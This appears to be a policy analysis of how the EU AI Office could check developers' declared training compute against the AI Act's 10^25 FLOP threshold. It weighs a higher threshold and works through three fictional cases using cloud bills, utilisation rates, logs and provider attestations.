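If a company is hiding an ordinary model just above the threshold, the Commission may find it harder to designate the model under Article 52(4) than to prove how much compute was used to train it. The guidelines say that the bar for "high-impact capabilities" will rise as models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may be far behind the leaders of late 2026, so the Commission might well fail to show that it is equivalent to the most advanced models, as Article 52(4) requires. Article 51(2) nevertheless presumes from the model's training compute that it has high-impact capabilities, and the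 provider has to produce evidence against this. In such a case, the compute figure is the Commission's best evidence.

A designation under Article 52(4) also comes late. Suppose a company puts a model on the EU market on 1 March, the AI Office starts to suspect it in June, and the Commission designates it on 1 December. If the Commission can prove that the model was above the threshold in March, the company has been in breach for at least nine months and risks a fine. If the Commission can only rely on Annex XIII, the extra duties, such as evaluating systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, begin only in December, after people have been using the model for nine months.

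Evidence of a model's reach takes even longer to appear, because the model needs time after release to gain 10,000 business users, whereas its training compute is largely fixed beforehand.

The Commission has also been slow to develop the criteria. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) relayed an MLex report about an internal Commission note that listed the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether this meant no action in 2026. The Commission can apply Annex XIII as it stands, but without more detailed criteria, each designation would involve a new argument about what "equivalent" means.

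### What a higher threshold would change

The same internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as a product of 2023 technology. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without a new law.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would shorten the screening list considerably at first. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are estimated to be above 10^26. Some of the other eight might be above it too.

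The remaining models would also be easier to find. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 GPU-hours, or 33,000 chips for 90 days. At €2 per GPU-hour, that costs €140 million. Few companies could pay for this, and those that could would struggle to hide a cluster that large. Many of the little-known developers near the present threshold would no longer be covered.

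Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would reduce the number of models above it only temporarily. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it had found above 10^25 in June 2025. If that is right, the higher threshold would delay the growth by about a year and a half. Epoch AI projected over 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030, with a range of about 60 to 500 depending on investment and the number of developers. A threshold of 10^27 would delay the growth by about another year, and more than 100 models would still exceed it by 2030.

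| Threshold (FLOP) | Models that Epoch AI found by mid-2025 | Projection for the start of 2027 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33, and 22 more not ruled out | Not given | Not given |
| 10^26 | 2, and possibly some without an estimate | About 30 | Over 200 |
| 10^27 | None with an estimate that high | Not given | Over 100 |

A higher threshold would not make compute estimates more accurate. At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office has to work out whether a closed model used 8 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. At 10^26, it would have the same problem with figures ten times as large, though for fewer models.

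If the Commission raised the threshold, it would also have to rely more on Article 52(4), which lets it designate models as having systemic risk. A developer that trained a highly efficient model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to notify anyone, however capable the model was. Designation would be the only way to apply the systemic-risk rules to such a model, so the Commission should finish the criteria for systemic risk at the same time as it raises the threshold.

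## Three cases worked through, with and without cloud records

The three cases are fictional. In each, a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, to train a model that it sells in the EU. The AI Office looks first at the notification, then at the model provider's documents, then at a voluntary attestation, and finally at the full cloud records, which it has no power to demand.

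### Which utilisation to apply to a bill

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B achieved a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 H100 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% when training on very long texts. These rates cover the time the chips spent training.

A cloud bill also covers time when the chips were not computing. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page with Meta's published details of the model family, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. At full theoretical speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Meta's total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 35% of this.

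Interruptions explain part of the gap between 35% and 41%. Meta's training jobs stopped 466 times in 54 days, and the company says only that more than 90% of the elapsed time was useful training. The GPU-hours may also include work after pre-training. A checker who applied the 41% figure to all the hours would get 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18% too high.

Some developers report higher rates. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56% on H100s, although its runs took fewer than 16,000 GPU-hours each. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for a ByteDance system with 12,288 chips. The cases therefore use Erben and colleagues' range of 20% to 60%, with Meta's 35% as a benchmark for billed hours.

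They also assume 16-bit arithmetic unless stated otherwise, since the same bill could represent twice as much compute in 8-bit.

### Case one: the bill and the declaration agree

A developer notifies the AI Office of a dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. The developer declares 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its invoices show 20 million GPU-hours.

If the notification gives the parameters and tokens, the AI Office can immediately check that 6 × 200 billion × 18 trillion is 2.16 × 10^25, but not whether the inputs are true. Even if the compute was 30% lower than declared, it would be about 1.5 × 10^25, still above the threshold. The exact figure matters mainly if the developer objects to the classification or the Commission raises the threshold.

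The invoices allow a second check. At full speed, 20 million GPU-hours would give 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the declared figure implies a utilisation of about 30%. This is plausible, as it is only a little below Meta's 35%.

However, the same invoices would also fit many other totals, depending on utilisation and on how much of the work the Commission excludes, such as evaluations and failed experiments:

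| Utilisation | No excluded work | 25% of hours excluded | 50% of hours excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

The declaration is equally consistent with a run at 30% utilisation with no excluded work and a run at 40% with a quarter of the hours excluded, and the invoices can't show which happened. They also can't rule out a larger run, because if the developer had trained on 24 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation, its total would be 2.9 × 10^25 and its bill would be the same.

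#### A missing stage

The developer's logs could show whether it left anything out. Suppose they record 15.2 million GPU-hours of pre-training at 40% utilisation, which matches the declared figure. The other 4.8 million hours need an explanation. If the developer used them to generate private training data at 25% utilisation, that adds 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

In that case, the developer has omitted a stage that counts, even though the bill matches its declaration and the error is within 30%. The AI Office would find the omission only if it asked what each block of hours was used for.

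#### What the cloud provider could add

A billing attestation would confirm that the developer had not altered its invoices, but the AI Office would still have the same table of possible totals. A measured utilisation of 40% over 15.2 million training hours would be much better evidence, because it would support the pre-training figure without relying on the developer's token count.

The cloud provider would have to say whether its measurement included recomputation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which recomputation adds half to the declared compute. At that ratio, the chips in case one would have performed 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and an honest declaration would look far too low. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on texts of 8,000 tokens without recomputation, so no standard correction would suit every developer.

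A billing total could be enough on its own if the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Twenty million GPU-hours could not reach that figure in 16-bit arithmetic, even at full theoretical speed, and would give about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit at 60% utilisation. The developer could therefore make a strong case that its model was below the new threshold without disclosing any logs.

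#### Was the notification late?

The full cloud records would be most useful for establishing dates. Suppose they show that the developer signed a contract on 12 January for 10,000 chips over 90 days and that training started on 2 March. The developer notified the AI Office on 10 April.

The contract provided 21.6 million GPU-hours, enough to cross the threshold at 13% utilisation. The developer might have intended some of the chips for other work, as Meta did when it pre-trained Llama 3 on at most 16,000 of the 24,000 chips in its cluster. But two-thirds of the contracted hours would still have been enough at 20% utilisation.

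This doesn't mean that the two weeks began on 12 January. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's knowledge typically improves before a run:

| Stage | Typical time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | The most compute it will have, and a rough model size |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | The design, the amount of data and a rough compute estimate |
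| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks | A more reliable estimate, based on test results |
| Committing resources | Up to 2 weeks | The final configuration and a high-confidence estimate |

On 12 January, the developer was seven weeks from training and may still have been designing the model. By 2 March it must have had a good estimate. On the Commission's reading of the Act, the notification was therefore due by 16 March at the latest, and the developer was at least 25 days late. The AI Office would need the developer's compute plan or budget approval to show a longer delay. The developer has a copy of the contract, so the AI Office would need the cloud records mainly in case that copy is false or missing.

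### Case two: the bill fits both answers

A developer plans to train a model with 90 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. Before training, it estimates that this will take 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and it does not notify the AI Office. Its invoices later show 9 million GPU-hours.

There is no notification to check. The AI Office might find the compute estimate in the model's technical documentation, if the developer had to prepare any and the Office requests it. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so with an acceptable estimate of 8.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

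At full speed, 9 million GPU-hours would give 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's estimate implies 25% utilisation across all those hours. The model would cross the threshold at about 31%, and at Meta's 35% the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer therefore has to explain either why its chips ran so slowly or which hours don't count.

The more hours the developer can exclude, the faster the remaining ones would have to run to reach the threshold:

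| Share of hours excluded | GPU-hours that count | Utilisation needed to cross, 16-bit | Utilisation needed to cross, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 million | 31% | 16% |
| 10% | 8.1 million | 35% | 17% |
| 20% | 7.2 million | 39% | 20% |
| 30% | 6.3 million | 45% | 22% |
| 40% | 5.4 million | 52% | 26% |
| 50% | 4.5 million | 62% | 31% |

If the developer proves that half the hours were excluded work and that it used 16-bit arithmetic, the AI Office can close the case, because 62% is above the realistic range. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic, proving that half the hours were excluded would not be enough to close the case. The AI Office should therefore ask about the number format before it argues about evaluations.

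#### How much of a bill is excluded work?

The answer depends on what the invoices cover. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If the 9 million hours are everything the company rented for research in a year, half of them could easily have gone to experiments. The claim would be harder to believe if the company had reserved the chips for this one model.

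A checker also shouldn't assume that excluded work had the same utilisation as the rest. According to Epoch AI, experiments tend to achieve lower utilisation than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose the average over all 9 million hours was 28%, and 3 million of them went on failed experiments at 15%. The other 6 million must have averaged 34.5%, which gives 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A checker who removed the 3 million hours but kept the 28% average would get 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a fifth too low.

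#### Two sets of logs for one bill

The developer's logs can settle the matter, and either of these sets would fit the invoices:

| | Logs A | Logs B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 18.8 trillion |
| GPU-hours that count | 6.2 million | 7.5 million |
| Utilisation | 36% | 38% |
| GPU-hours of excluded work | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Cumulative training compute | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
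| Notification required? | No | Yes |

Logs A show that the developer's original estimate was right. Logs B show that the developer extended the run by 4 trillion tokens, perhaps because the early results were good. The estimate was still honest when the developer made it, but the two weeks for notifying would start on the day the developer knew that the extension would take the run over the threshold. An internal approval might show when that was.

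#### Would the cloud provider's evidence settle it?

A billing attestation would again confirm only the 9 million hours. Measured utilisation would narrow the range, but logs A and B differ mostly in how many hours count, and by just two percentage points in utilisation.

If all the excluded work was evaluation, a cloud provider that could recognise training might be able to tell the two cases apart, because it would see about 6.2 million hours of training in one and 7.5 million in the other. But if the excluded work was failed training experiments, it would see 9 million hours in both.

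Full cloud records might also show how the developer arranged the chips. Suppose it ran 5,000 of them as a single cluster for 52 days, or 6.24 million GPU-hours, and spread the remaining 2.76 million hours over small groups. Erben and colleagues treat a large number of chips on a fast network as a simple sign of a large training run. If only the big cluster's hours count, the developer would have needed 45% utilisation to cross the threshold. That is higher than Meta achieved, so the developer looks less likely to have crossed it than it did from the bill alone.

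The small groups could still change the answer, because developers can easily spread data generation across small clusters. If the main run achieved 40%, it used 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Using half of the remaining hours to generate private data at 25% would add 1.2 × 10^24, bringing the total to just over 10^25.

So even with everything the cloud provider has, the AI Office would need the developer's job logs. If these no longer exist, it would have only the 9 million hours and a possible total between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, before any exclusions. That would justify further questions but be a weak basis for a fine. The AI Office might do better to consider designating the model based on its capabilities, if they are strong enough.

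### Case three: neither cloud shows a crossing

A developer that has not notified any model uses 4 million GPU-hours at cloud A and another 4 million at cloud B. At 40% utilisation, that is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP at each cloud and 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

With no notification, the AI Office would need some other reason to look at the developer, such as a tip or an outside estimate of the model's compute. It could then request the invoices. If the developer supplied all of them, the AI Office would see 8 million chip-hours and calculate that the training run would reach the threshold at about 35% utilisation. If the developer supplied only those from cloud A, the calculation would give 70%, and the model would seem safely below the threshold.

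| Utilisation | One cloud | Both clouds | Share of excluded work that brings the total down to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | Already below |
| 40% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 | 12% |
| 50% | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.42 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 60% | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.71 × 10^25 | 41% |

The two bills therefore have to be added together, but the sum alone doesn't settle whether the developer must notify. At Meta's overall utilisation rate, the developer would be just under the threshold. At 40%, it would be over, but would fall back below if about a million of the billed hours went to evaluations. Utilisation may also differ between the clouds. If the developer pre-trained its model at cloud A at 40% and generated private data at cloud B at 25%, the total would be 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and no notification would be due.

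#### Attestations from each cloud

Cloud A could sign an accurate statement that the customer used 4 million GPU-hours and was very unlikely to have crossed the threshold on its hardware in 16-bit arithmetic. Cloud B could do the same. If the AI Office received only one of these statements, it might wrongly clear the developer. An attestation from a single cloud should therefore always come with the developer's signed list of every other place where it trained models or generated data.

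With both statements, the AI Office still has to make sure that it is adding comparable figures:

- **Hours:** One cloud might report reserved hours and the other only hours in use. If 15% of the hours at cloud A were idle, the true sum is 7.4 million. At 40% utilisation during the active hours, that gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.14 × 10^25.
- **Resold capacity:** If cloud B rents its chips from cloud A, the same 4 million hours may appear in both statements. The data centre's address and the rental dates should reveal this.

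#### One model or two?

The developer may have trained two separate models with 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP each, in which case it had nothing to notify. The cloud providers' data may not show whether it trained one model or two. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that identifying the particular model is largely impossible without looking at the customer's code or data.

Training one model at both clouds at the same time would be technically difficult. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training on scattered hardware, includes INTELLECT-1, reportedly the first model with 10 billion parameters trained this way. A dense model of that size would need about 190 trillion tokens to use 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model in case three is probably much larger.

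But the developer doesn't have to use both clouds at once. It can train at cloud A until the contract ends, copy the weights to cloud B and continue. It might do this because cloud B is cheaper or because cloud A has no more chips available, so splitting a run is not in itself evidence of evasion.

Full records from both clouds could make it look very likely that the two clusters were used for a single training run. Suppose the large cluster at cloud A stopped on 30 April, one of the same size started at cloud B on 3 May, and the customer uploaded several hundred gigabytes in between. The upload might have been training data rather than weights, but the AI Office would know which checkpoints to ask for. If the first checkpoint at cloud B matches the last one at cloud A, the compute from both clouds belongs to the same model.

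Records from cloud B alone could also help, because they would show the upload and perhaps a training run that started at full scale without the usual small tests. This would be a reason to ask where the developer had worked before, even if it had never mentioned cloud A.

#### Proving that there was no crossing

An honest developer in case three could try to prove that it stayed below the threshold by accounting for all 4 million hours at each cloud, much as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes for whole data centres.

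The developer could still have used a third cloud. If its total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, another 500,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation would take it over the threshold. Neither cloud A nor cloud B can rule this out, so the AI Office has to rely on the developer's list of sites and check it against payments.

### Which errors each source would reveal

The table assumes that every document is authentic. "Full cloud records" means the records of every cloud provider the developer used, matched to the right customer.

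| Error | Notification alone | Model provider's documents | Voluntary attestation | Full cloud records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Yes, if it states the inputs | Yes | Only if the result implies an impossible utilisation | Only if the result implies an impossible utilisation |
| Omitted training stage | No, unless the description of the method reveals it | Yes, if the logs cover all the work | Sometimes, as hours that the developer has to explain | Often, as unexplained hours, but the logs must show whether they count |
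| Late notification | No, because it doesn't show when the developer knew | Yes, from compute plans and approvals | Partly, if it includes contract dates | Partly, from contract and start dates, which don't show what the developer intended |
| No notification | No, because there is nothing to check | Yes, if the AI Office already suspects the developer and receives records from every site | Rarely, because the developer has to agree to it and may have used another cloud | They would identify developers worth questioning, but close cases would still depend on the logs |
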